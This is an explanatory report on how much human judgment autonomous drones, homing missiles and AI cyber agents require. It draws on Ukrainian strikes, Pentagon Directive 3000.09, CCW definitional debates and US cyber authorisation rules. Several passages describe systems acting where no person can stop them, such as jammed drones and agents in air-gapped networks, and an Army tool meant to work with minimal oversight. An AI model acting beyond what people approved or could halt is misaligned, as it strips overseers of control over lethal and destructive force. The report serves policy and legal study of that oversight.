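# Human authority over autonomous weapons and AI-run cyber operations

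## What is delegated when a machine carries out an attack

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. This definition follows the US Department of Defense's current policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Such weapons predate most of the debate about them. Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own in the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The computing has since become cheap. The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) reports that drones in Ukraine often run their targeting software on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer.

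Software can also carry out cyber operations on authority a person gave beforehand. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty forum that decides by consensus. They still disagree about how much a person must decide, and when.

### One strike, from order to impact

One morning in 2025, a Ukrainian surveillance drone spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at the edge of Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A pilot attacked twice with ordinary quadcopters, but Russian radio jammers stopped him both times. A pilot called Lipa and his navigator, Bober, made the third attempt with a Bumblebee, a drone that could finish an attack without a pilot. It came from a venture led by Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

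In The New York Times's account, one of the Bumblebee's cameras focused on the eastern side of one building. Bober checked the picture, then a digital map, and agreed that they had the right place. Lipa flicked a switch, and from then on the drone flew itself. It lost its signal on the way down but kept correcting its heading and speed until it hit an outside wall and exploded. Another drone filmed the impact. Nobody could tell whether the blast had hurt any Russian soldiers, but Lipa thought the team would now move.

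Another Ukrainian attack, if it happened as its source describes, left far less to people. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports that in mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their communications link, searched for targets and struck them with no person involved in the final decision. The claim comes only from the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. Kokhanovskyy said that the drones sent back no video and that his company has not repeated the trial, according to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. Piloted drones checked afterwards, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* gives the count as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". This is thin evidence for a historic first, but the account explains how such an attack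 would work clearly enough to compare it with Borysivka.

| Decision | Borysivka, 2025 | Chasiv Yar, 2024, as the drone maker tells it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the objective | People: kill or drive off a drone team | People: kill whatever was in one area of the front |
| Finding the target | People, using a surveillance drone | Software |
| Identifying it | Bober, from a camera image and a map | Software |
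| Approving the attack | Lipa and Bober, for one building | People, for the area; nobody, for any one target |
| Releasing the weapon | Lipa, with the switch | People launched the drones; software began each strike |
| Stopping the attack | Nobody, once the signal had gone | Nobody |
| Assessing the result | People, from another drone's video | People, with piloted drones sent later |

At Borysivka, the software took over little more than the final descent. At Chasiv Yar, it reportedly took over finding, identifying and approving each target. Most of the controversy is about these decisions.

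Activation is the moment a person sets a weapon or cyber tool to work, after which it can act without further orders. Lipa's switch and the launch at Chasiv Yar are examples. Execution is everything from then until the attack ends, which may be a single dive or a long search with several engagements. An engagement is the use of force against one target or one defined group of targets. In delegated execution, software carries out an attack within limits that a person approved beforehand.

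Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper on AI systems in general, that delegating a task includes handing over authority and responsibility, and that somebody has to answer for the outcome. This definition fits an officer who gives a job to a sergeant, but it fits a drone badly because nobody can court-martial a drone that acts on an officer's authority. The Pentagon's AI principles leave responsibility with its personnel. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026) goes further, holding that people must determine whether their attacks are lawful and cannot delegate those determinations to machine processes. So even under the Pentagon's more permissive principles, the machine receives authority to act and people keep the responsibility.

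### Permission, ability and the power to stop

Arguments about these weapons often fail to distinguish between what a weapon can do, what its users are allowed to let it do, and whether anyone can stop it.

A drone may be able to do more of an attack by itself than it is permitted to do. The Altius drones made by Anduril, an American arms company, can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. Just Security judges that one could fly the whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision on each target. That restriction is partly a matter of operating procedure, which a commander can change without buying a new drone.

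A machine's ability can also fall short of the permission it was given. A commander may authorise attacks on tanks alone and send a drone whose software mistakes a tractor for a tank. Directive 3000.09 calls the resulting attack an "unintended engagement", a term that covers force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not mean to target.

The ability to stop an attack is also a separate power. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company, makes a module called Underdog that takes over the last stretch of a drone's flight, up to 2,000 metres in the summer 2025 version. The New York Times watched a test in which the pilot placed a cursor over a moving car, selected "pixel lock" and lifted his hands from the controls. The drone dived at the car. He took back control at the last moment, sent the drone round, and did it again. He could do so because his radio link worked. But pilots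 want the module largely because jammers break that link, and without it they cannot override the drone. By the end of 2025 NORDA had supplied frontline units with more than 50,000 modules.

Designers can also build in conditions that make a weapon stop without a radio call. Under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, a system that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must break it off or get further input from an operator. Under the superseded 2012 version, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft that lost its link could not go on to pick targets that no authorised operator had selected. Although that rule was American, the Bumblebee at Borysivka acted consistently with it when it lost contact and kept to the building Lipa had given it.

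### Setting authority in advance

Someone who will be absent when a decision is made has to make part of it in advance, and armed forces had ways of doing this long before AI. Rules of engagement are a military's orders on when its members may use force, against whom and how much. Target lists contain what commanders have approved for attack, and no-strike lists contain what nobody may attack. Commanders also draw boundaries on a map and set hours to limit where and when force may be used.

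Air defence also uses weapons-control orders, which set how much a crew must know before it fires. Under "weapons hold", the crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at aircraft it has identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at any aircraft it has not identified as friendly. The order therefore determines in advance when a crew may fire at an unidentified aircraft.

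Limits on area and time are easy to write into software, but if a rule depends on whether someone shows hostile intent, somebody has to replace it with things a sensor can measure. The usual substitute is a "target profile", a general description of what the weapon should attack. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law*, sensor readings that fit the profile trigger the strike, so the user does not choose the specific target or even know what it will be. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, contrasts this with a commander who stipulates "where and when" force will fall. An artillery officer chooses the place and time of a strike, and the shell hits whatever is there, while an officer using a target profile chooses the kind of target, and the place and time depend on where something matching it appears.

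These limits can partly make up for one another. A crude profile does less harm in a small, empty area than in a city. Smith, in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, reads the Chasiv Yar account in roughly this way. In that reading, the human decided that the drones could attack anything they identified inside a set area, and the decision was easier to justify because the front line was depopulated. Lawyers disagree about whether such a broad approval satisfies the law, which requires attackers to aim at a "specific military objective". According to SIPRI (2023), the Stockholm peace research institute, some read the phrase as allowing a class of targets, while others insist that an autonomous weapon must have one particular target.

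An autonomous weapon can also stay within its pre-set limits when the target a commander approved is gone. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The area and vehicle type still match, but the formation no longer exists, and it is unclear whether the swarm may hunt the tanks one by one.

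A cyber operation has the same structure. A commander might approve wiping one air-defence network between midnight and 4 a.m., with a list of the machines the code may touch. An operator launches the code, which finds those machines, checks them against the list and erases their data. The network may be too isolated for anyone outside to call off the attack. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to cyber tools, which have their own authorisation rules.

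### The duties that all sides cite

All sides in the debate over autonomous weapons argue from three duties in the law of war: distinction, proportionality and precautions. The main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, available as the ICRC's *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. The United States has not ratified it but accepts all three duties.

Distinction means telling combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and attacking only the military ones. An abandoned warehouse is a civilian object. It can become a military objective when a drone team works from it, and a civilian object again if the team leaves and a displaced family moves in, even though it looks the same from the air. People can change status faster. A soldier who clearly surrenders after a drone has launched is no longer a lawful target once the attacker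 recognises the surrender or should have recognised it, which is an awkward test to apply when no person is watching.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm an attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. An ammunition truck alone on an open road is an easy case. If the truck pulls up beside a crowded bus, its military value does not change, but the likely death toll is many times higher. Yet a target profile written for the truck matches it equally well in both places.

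Precautions are practical steps to limit harm to civilians. *Principle of precautions*, part of a legal toolkit from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, includes verifying the target, giving effective warning and choosing suitable weapons and methods. The duty falls on those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack. Bober took a precaution when he checked the camera image against his map. Striking a factory at night, when the workers are at home, is another. If a repair crew turns up that night, the timing no longer keeps civilians out of danger. According to *Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019), the law then expects an attacker to be in a position to assess the likely harm and to suspend or cancel the attack.

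### What an AI agent adds

In all the weapons described so far, people decided in advance what the software would look for or aim at. Harpy's designers chose radar emissions as its trigger. Lipa gave the Bumblebee a building as its target, and the software worked out how to get there. An AI agent is software, now usually built on a language model, that plans steps towards a goal and uses tools to carry them out. An agent told to disrupt an airfield's supply has to work out what "disrupt" covers, whether the fuel depot or the scheduling computer matters more, and what to do first. The person who activates the agent approves a goal, and may do so before a plan exists.

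Limits on area, hours and targets can still constrain an agent, but they exclude only what somebody thought to exclude. Agents can also delegate parts of a job to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that in long delegation chains, where each agent follows any instruction that doesn't break a firm prohibition, a small misreading of the original intent passes down the chain unchallenged. They also argue for stricter controls on irreversible tasks. Their examples are making a financial trade and deleting a database, but a lethal strike is also irreversible.

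The arms supplier Scale AI already promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and execute multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such systems would fall under the Pentagon's policy, which classifies weapons by what their operators select.

### When the judgment has to happen

Official definitions of autonomous weapons mainly concern what happens after activation. The Pentagon's main criterion is the absence of "further intervention". Sari (2026) quotes a newer definition from the chair of the CCW's expert group, which adds identifying the target to the steps a weapon can take without operator intervention. Neither definition depends on how much thought went into the attack beforehand. The same weapon would have the same label whether planners had spent a week studying an empty valley or a crew had taken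 a minute to draw a box around a village.

The law's wording on timing offers some support to each side of the debate over whether a person must exercise judgment when activating a weapon, during the attack, or both. SIPRI (2021) treats when the law's rules apply as a separate issue. Proportionality concerns the harm an attacker expects and the advantage anticipated, which a commander can weigh before launch. But whether an object is a military objective depends on the circumstances "ruling at the time", and a duty to cancel an attack is of little use once nobody can cancel it. The Pentagon calls for appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force but does not require an operator to control every engagement. The ICRC responds that the law presupposes human judgment in the particular context, which is hard to exercise when the user does not know the target, place or moment of the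 attack.

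## How weapons are classed by what the operator decides

People who disagree about when a person must exercise judgment still have to agree on which weapons they mean. Public debate has borrowed much of its vocabulary from Directive 3000.09, which classes a weapon by who selects its targets. How sophisticated the software is makes no difference. The 2023 text has three classes:

- An autonomous weapon system, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator".
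- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous weapon "designed to provide operators with the ability to intervene and terminate engagements", and to do it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

The US Department of Defense defines selection as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. Software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and track potential targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. The department's directive forbids none of the three classes, though many autonomous weapons need a senior review that semi-autonomous ones do not. Contrary to news reports, US policy does not prohibit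 developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress.

Academics and journalists often refer instead to a "loop", the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. The Congressional Research Service places the human "in the loop" for semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" for supervised weapons and "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons. These terms are convenient but misleading in two ways.

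The directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous, because a person who can stop an engagement has still not chosen the target. The loop terms put supervised weapons in a separate class. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore cover every supervised weapon under the directive's definition, but none if "autonomous" means "out of the loop."

The directive classes weapons by who chose the target, regardless of whether anyone is watching when the weapon hits it. "In the loop" also suggests a person who stays involved until impact, but many semi-autonomous weapons are missiles that nobody can call back after launch. A supervised gun counts as more autonomous, yet it may have a sailor beside it who can stop it in mid-burst.

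### Five weapons in the scheme

The US Navy's Phalanx, a rapid-firing ship's gun with its own radar, is a clear example of supervised autonomy. It is built to shoot down missiles in the last kilometre or two before they hit. A missile skimming the waves leaves the crew only seconds to respond, so the gun has an automatic mode in which it detects, tracks and fires by itself. It counts as autonomous in this mode, though a sailor watches and can order it to hold fire. In manual mode the gun still detects and tracks the missile, but a sailor must approve the shot, which makes it semi-autonomous. The crew can therefore change the gun's class by switching modes.

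The directive classes "fire and forget" homing missiles as semi-autonomous, even though some lock on to a target only after launch. For example, an anti-ship missile flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and in that time a frigate at 30 knots moves about five and a half kilometres. So the crew fires at the place where it expects the frigate to be. Near the end of the flight, the missile's seeker switches on and the missile attacks what the seeker finds. The area the seeker can search is its "acquisition basket", and the missile counts as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the basket holds only the targets they selected.

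If a ferry has strayed into the basket, the missile may hit the ferry. If a captain fires the same missile down a strait to hit whatever warship is there, no operator has selected a target, so the missile is working as an autonomous weapon even though the missile itself is unchanged.

Israel's Harpy drone is designed to hunt in roughly that way. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is, as Aurel Sari, a law professor, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). It circles, listens for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars, and dives on a match. If the radar goes silent, the drone breaks off. Before launch, people have decided that hostile radars are lawful targets, which signatures belong in the library, and how close a match has to be. But the drone selects which radar it hits, which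 makes it autonomous under the directive. If scouts had already found one radar and knew of no others nearby, a crew could send Harpy against that one, and the case for calling it semi-autonomous would be about as strong as it is for a homing missile.

The Switchblade 600, made by the American company AeroVironment, is a loitering munition, a small drone that can circle before it dives and explodes. Just Security reports that in earlier versions, an operator flew the drone, chose the target, and mostly kept control until the final dive. The software could finish that dive without a radio link. Lipa and Bober used this arrangement at Borysivka, and it is semi-autonomous even if nobody can stop the drone in its last seconds.

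Anduril's Altius is the hardest of the five to classify. It can fly a whole mission alone, which would make it autonomous, but an operator must approve each target, which would make it semi-autonomous. Anduril has also marketed it as having an "operator on the loop", which suggests a supervised weapon.

The directive's definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. An autonomous weapon is one that "can" select and engage targets, while a semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended" to engage only what an operator has selected. A drone that can choose its own targets fits both definitions if its unit has orders not to let it. Just Security resolves the overlap by calling a weapon autonomous only if it is both able and authorised to select targets. For purposes of review, the directive counts a weapon with both modes as autonomous only if somebody intends to use the autonomous mode.

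Outsiders can rarely check what an operator intended. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, without a data link to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes. Examining a wrecked Kargu-2 might show what its software could do, but probably not what its users had told it to do.

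### When the formation scatters

The limit of the semi-autonomous class is less clear when an operator selects a whole group of targets at once, as the class allows. The directive defines a "specific target group" as "a discrete group of potential targets", such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks". Neither a general class of targets nor a particular model of tank qualifies.

In Just Security's hypothetical, a brigade launches drones 20 minutes after scouts spot a tank formation, and the formation scatters before the drones arrive. If the tanks can cross open country at 30 kilometres an hour, any of them could be 10 kilometres from where the scouts saw it by the time the drones launch. The search area is then a circle of more than 300 square kilometres, and it grows while the drones are in the air. Other tanks of the same model may be inside it. One tank may have broken down, with a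 crew that is trying to surrender. If both armies use the same Soviet designs, some of the tanks may belong to the brigade.

Whether the drones may hunt for the ten tanks depends on what the commander selected. If the commander selected the formation itself, the drones lost their approved target when the tanks dispersed. Under the directive's design rules, they have to break off or go back to an operator. This reading is the safest for bystanders, but the enemy can easily exploit it, since tank crews who see drones coming will scatter anyway. It also leaves open how far the tanks must scatter before they stop being a formation. Eight tanks in line and two in a ditch presumably still count as one.

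The commander may have selected ten particular tanks, which remain approved targets wherever they go. The drones may then hunt them one by one, provided they can tell those ten from any others. They could do so if a scout drone had kept all ten in view and passed on their positions. If the scout lost sight of them for even a few minutes, the drones would struggle to identify them by camera, because one T-72 looks much like another.

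In practice the drones may have only a general description of a tank and a boundary to search within. Letting them attack anything that matches means selecting targets by type, and the directive expressly excludes types of target from its definition of a specific target group. The attack could still go ahead if the Pentagon had approved the drones as autonomous weapons. But their classification would have changed from semi-autonomous to autonomous during the flight, with no change to their code and perhaps without anyone noticing.

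The rule for homing missiles gives some support to the semi-autonomous label when the tanks are on an empty steppe. If scouts report no other armour for 15 kilometres around, any tank the drones find is very probably one of the ten, just as the only ship in a seeker's basket is very probably the frigate. But a missile's seeker searches a limited area at the end of a short flight, whereas a swarm might search hundreds of square kilometres for half an hour while other vehicles drive in. Just Security says that hunting the scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and it asks the Pentagon to clarify how tightly bound a group has to be. The request is reasonable, because the directive gives three examples of a specific target group (a flight of aircraft, a formation of tanks and a flotilla of ships) but no test for deciding other cases.

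CCW delegates faced the same problem in the final session of their expert group, in August and September 2026. Their draft definition excluded weapons used against a target, or group of targets, that a person had determined beforehand. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of the session, records a dispute over where to put the word "specific". The chair suggested "specific group of targets". Bangladesh wanted "group of specific targets", so that a person would have to determine each target, and warned that the chair's version could let a machine pick individuals within a broader category. South Korea agreed with the chair that moving the word would make it redundant.

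Under Bangladesh's wording, the draft's rules would apply to the drones hunting the ten tanks unless somebody had picked out each tank. Under the chair's wording, a government could argue that selecting the formation was enough to exempt the drones from the rules.

Ireland pointed out another weakness in the exclusion, which is that an operator's assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels. Ireland backed a Brazilian proposal that, as Panama described it, would refer to the moment and circumstances of the attack. With that addition, sighting a formation before launch would probably not exclude the drones from the definition if the formation no longer existed when the drones attacked.

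### What a ban would cover

The Pentagon uses its definitions to determine which internal rules an American weapon has to meet. A treaty can require governments to give up the weapons that fit its definition.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons about as broadly as the Pentagon does, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It proposes banning only those that are unpredictable or that target people. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) words the second ban to cover any weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The ICRC would restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. An object that is a target only because soldiers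 are using it, such as a borrowed bus, may be civilian again by the time a weapon finds it.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the CCW expert group's working draft as of that December, covers a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. The combination must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon is still covered even if an operator set the parameters of its targets, or if somebody can use it merely to damage objects. The draft prohibits only those weapons whose users cannot anticipate and limit their effects as the law requires, and those that nobody could use lawfully for other reasons.

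The group dropped the word "identify" from the definition in May 2025, and the chair restored it in December and added the sentence about parameters, according to the *CCW Report* published by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Sari would remove the word again. He argues in the Lieber Institute article that people always do some of the identifying, because somebody has to write the target profile and decide how confident the machine must be in a match. If a weapon has to perform all three tasks to count, a government could point to a token human contribution to one of them and claim that its weapon falls outside the definition.

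A bill in the U.S. Congress avoids that loophole by joining the same three verbs with "or". But the "or" also means that the bill's general definition, read literally, would class the Switchblade and most homing missiles as autonomous, since they can engage a target without further intervention once an operator has selected it.

China's approach is far narrower. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and proposed banning only the first kind. An unacceptable weapon has a lethal payload, operates without human intervention or control for its entire mission, and cannot be stopped once it has started. It also kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings in ways that go beyond human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would probably cover only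 weapons that no army would want. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks, so the ban would add little.

Harpy makes a useful test of these definitions, because armed forces have had it for decades and nobody seriously disputes how it works.

| If a treaty banned | Harpy would be | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every autonomous weapon as Directive 3000.09 defines it | Illegal | It chooses the radar after launch |
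| Every weapon in the CCW's December 2025 definition | Illegal | It identifies, selects and engages, and a library written by people does not exempt it |
| Only the weapons that the ICRC wants to prohibit | Legal, within limits | It targets military radars, and its users can predict what will trigger it |
| Only China's "unacceptable" weapons | Legal | It attacks listed signals, breaks off when they stop and does not rewrite its own targets |

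If the drone's library held images of soldiers instead of radar signals, it would launch, search and dive as before, and the Pentagon and CCW definitions would still cover it. The ICRC's proposal would outlaw it. China's category would not include it if its makers fitted a recall signal, or if its software stopped learning before it left the factory. Because a ban on that category would be so narrow, military powers could easily sign it, and it would change little.

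Some delegations also wanted the definition to cover only lethal weapons. In the CCW's final session, South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force" or "causing death to a person" to the definition's opening words. Harpy's makers could then have argued that it fell outside the definition because it destroys equipment. However, South Korea would have kept the clause under which a weapon still counts even if a particular use killed no one. Panama objected that the law of war protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property.

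### Software that chooses for other weapons

All these definitions concern what a weapon does after somebody activates it, but much military AI is used earlier. The Lieber Institute article describes how NATO's targeting cycle narrows down possible targets in stages. Political guidance sets which kinds of target the staff may consider. Analysts find and describe possible targets, then check the intelligence and confirm that each target is lawful. The staff rank the targets that remain, and just before the attack somebody confirms that the object in view is the right one.

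Suppose software finds and ranks 3,000 candidate targets and narrows them to a list of three. An officer picks one, and a crew fires a homing missile at it. Because an operator selected the target, the missile is semi-autonomous. The software is a decision-support tool, which falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The software did most of the choosing when it discarded the 2,997 candidates the officer never saw, but this doesn't affect the classification.

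The directive may not apply to any part of such an attack. If the software assigns the target to the nearest howitzer and the crew fires an ordinary shell, the directive exempts the shell as an unguided munition. It also exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", which presumably include the software.

Without the officer, the software would choose the target and send it straight to the missile. In *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande expect military software to work this way soon. They argue that a program can already "select and engage" in the directive's sense if it combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and decides when to strike, and that the Pentagon overlooks such programs because people still picture an autonomous weapon as a drone. Their main example of how far such software has come is Ukraine's Delta, which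 began in 2016 as a volunteers' digital map. It now takes in data from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports, keeps friendly drones out of each other's way and uses AI to analyse live video.

The directive has a gap here. The missile did not select its target, so by itself it is not autonomous. No operator selected the target either, so the missile is not being used as a semi-autonomous weapon. The software cannot count as the operator because, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the directive defines an operator as a person. The 2012 version, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) when it came out, used the term "human operator", but dropping "human" did not change the meaning.

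One way to close the gap is to count the missile and the software as a single weapon system. People already think of the Phalanx this way because its radar and computer come with the gun, but this is harder with software that serves hundreds of weapons in different units. The CCW draft is better suited to such cases because it covers "one or more weapons" together with the components that work with them. Delegates were still arguing over the phrase "functionally integrated" in the final session. New Zealand was flexible about the wording as long as it covered weapons and components that operate together to identify, select and engage targets.

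CSIS would rewrite the Pentagon's definition to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or in the software that commands one. The Pentagon had reason to consider such proposals because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 had given it 90 days to update the directive. The new definition would cover software that sends targets straight to missiles. But CSIS also describes its scope much more broadly, as any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction", which might include a program that schedules fuel deliveries to a bomber base. The definition itself would still not cover the software that cut 3,000 candidates to three, as long as an officer made the last choice.

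## How cyber operations are authorised and how much the software decides

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so a program that picks enemy computers and wipes them belongs to none of its three classes of weapon. The exclusion dates from the first version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). When the Pentagon kept it in 2023, the official Michael Horowitz told reporters that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement "at this time", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

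The exclusion exempts cyber tools from two requirements for autonomous weapons. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before formal development, and a second round of approval before any unit receives them. Their designers must also allow for appropriate levels of human judgment.

The law of war still applies to cyber operations in an armed conflict, and military lawyers review the legality of any cyber capability meant for use as a weapon. The Pentagon's general AI principles, reprinted in the directive, also apply. They call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour, which is a hard requirement to meet when the code is running inside a network that nobody outside can reach.

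### Who approves an American operation

The main document on offensive operations is National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which President Trump issued in 2018 and which remains classified. Under President Obama's earlier directive, an operation likely to have significant consequences needed the president's specific approval. John Bolton, the national security adviser who promoted the change, wrote in his memoir that he found the approval process "frozen solid". The Pentagon's general counsel said in 2020 that NSPM-13 allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for time-sensitive operations. CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon* identifies its best-known use as a 2018 operation in which the military disrupted internet access at a Russian troll farm.

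The State Department disliked the arrangement, partly because attacks often pass through other people's computers. CyberScoop's *State to gain authorities to monitor DOD cyber ops* gives the example of a harmful Russian server in an uninvolved country whose government may not know about it. American diplomats wanted more say in such cases. A revision sent to President Biden in November 2022 reportedly gave the White House details of planned operations well in advance and gave agencies a formal way to object, but the Pentagon kept most of its powers.

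The second Trump administration planned to re-examine NSPM-13, according to Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025). The law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* (August 2026) still used NSPM-13 as its reference point for how the military reviews and approves offensive operations. The text of NSPM-13 is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether any version mentions AI.

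Civilian supervision of Cyber Command, which runs the US military's cyber operations, is also divided. Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, oversees policy and the command's readiness, specialised equipment and civilian staff. But she told a House committee that she has no authority over operational matters, which stay in the military chain of command (Sutton, 2026).

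Congress mostly learns of operations afterwards. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations* require the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing within 48 hours after such an operation. Broadly, an operation is sensitive if it targets a country or group that the United States is not openly fighting and carries a substantial risk, such as collateral damage or political retaliation. Defensive operations can qualify too. The requirements exempt covert action, which has its own reporting rules, and training exercises to which every affected country has consented.

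The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for cyber weapons* sets the same 48-hour limit for notifying the committees after the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon, and it entitles them to the combined results of legal reviews every quarter. A separate quarterly briefing covers clandestine cyber operations. The duty to notify is the same whether an officer typed every command or an AI agent chose them all.

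NATO has no offensive cyber tools of its own. Since 2018, members have been able to offer "sovereign cyber effects" for alliance operations while keeping control of the tools. A NATO commander might ask for a radar network to be disabled for two hours, and a member state would then decide whether and how to do it. That state need not reveal its software, so the commander might never learn whether a person or an AI agent chose the steps. The alliance would therefore struggle to enforce a common standard of human control.

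### Plans for agents in 2026

Cyber Command said publicly in 2026 that existing military rules were enough for AI. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then its chief AI officer, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that if the command trained a model "to go hack an entire country", it would know about the hospitals and schools beforehand and would check that the model followed its instructions. He ruled out releasing a "human-out-of-the-loop tool". According to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026), the command requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" effort in fiscal 2026 and $138 million for 2027.

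Army Cyber Command, the Army's own cyber headquarters, has disclosed more. Since April 2026 its Task Force Lexington has trained agents in an isolated test network, then let them work in the Army's part of the Pentagon's network while people check and retrain them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads the command, said in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* that humans were responsible for all risk. In October, according to Lawrence (2026) in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, he said that no agent had strayed yet, but that the command was working out how to "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time".

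A second Army programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, is harder to reconcile with Novotny's promise. The Army wants a tool that moves through networks by itself, "identifying and neutralizing" targets. A public page for bidders requires it to "operate with minimal human oversight", including in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. Officials chose one company's bid on 8 October 2026, and their slides scheduled a prototype for about 23 November, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*. A leaked document for bidders describes the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. Under that document, "neutralizing" could mean disabling a threat temporarily, disabling it completely or deleting it, according to Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*.

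Novotny was describing what Cyber Command would permit, and the bidders' page describes what the tool must be able to do. These are compatible, since a commander could insist on closely supervising a tool that doesn't need it. But a commander can't closely supervise a tool inside an air-gapped network, because the tool has no way to report back. If the Army uses ECHOTRIBBLE there, people will have to make nearly all the judgments before they activate it.

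### Four kinds of cyber tool

Cyber tools differ in how much the software decides. The table sorts them by what a person knows when a tool is activated and what a person can stop afterwards.

| Tool | What the software decides | What a person knows at activation | What a person can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator at the keyboard | How to carry out each command | Which machine the next command should affect | Any command not yet sent |
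| Code that waits for stated conditions | Whether a machine meets the conditions | The conditions, but perhaps not when or where they will hold | The trigger, if the operator can still reach the code |
| Code that spreads by itself | Where to copy itself next | The starting point and the method of spreading, but not the final reach | Further releases, and existing copies only if a kill switch works |
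| An agent that chooses its own steps | The route, the tools and the order of work | The goal and the limits | Everything, if the agent depends on a server the operator controls; very little, if it runs alone |

Suppose a commander wants to wipe the computers of an enemy air-defence network. An operator at the keyboard can look at each machine before erasing it and stop if it holds a hospital's records. This is the closest of the four forms of control, but it weakens when the operator uses a script. One command can erase 400 machines in seconds, so approving the command amounts to approving the whole attack.

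Conditional code works much like the Harpy drone. Programmers might write the code to erase a machine only if it runs a certain radar program and the date falls before the end of the month. Such conditions can be narrower than anything a drone's camera could check, but how well they single out the intended target depends on what the programmers know about the network. If the civilian air-traffic service bought the same radar program, its computers will also meet the conditions.

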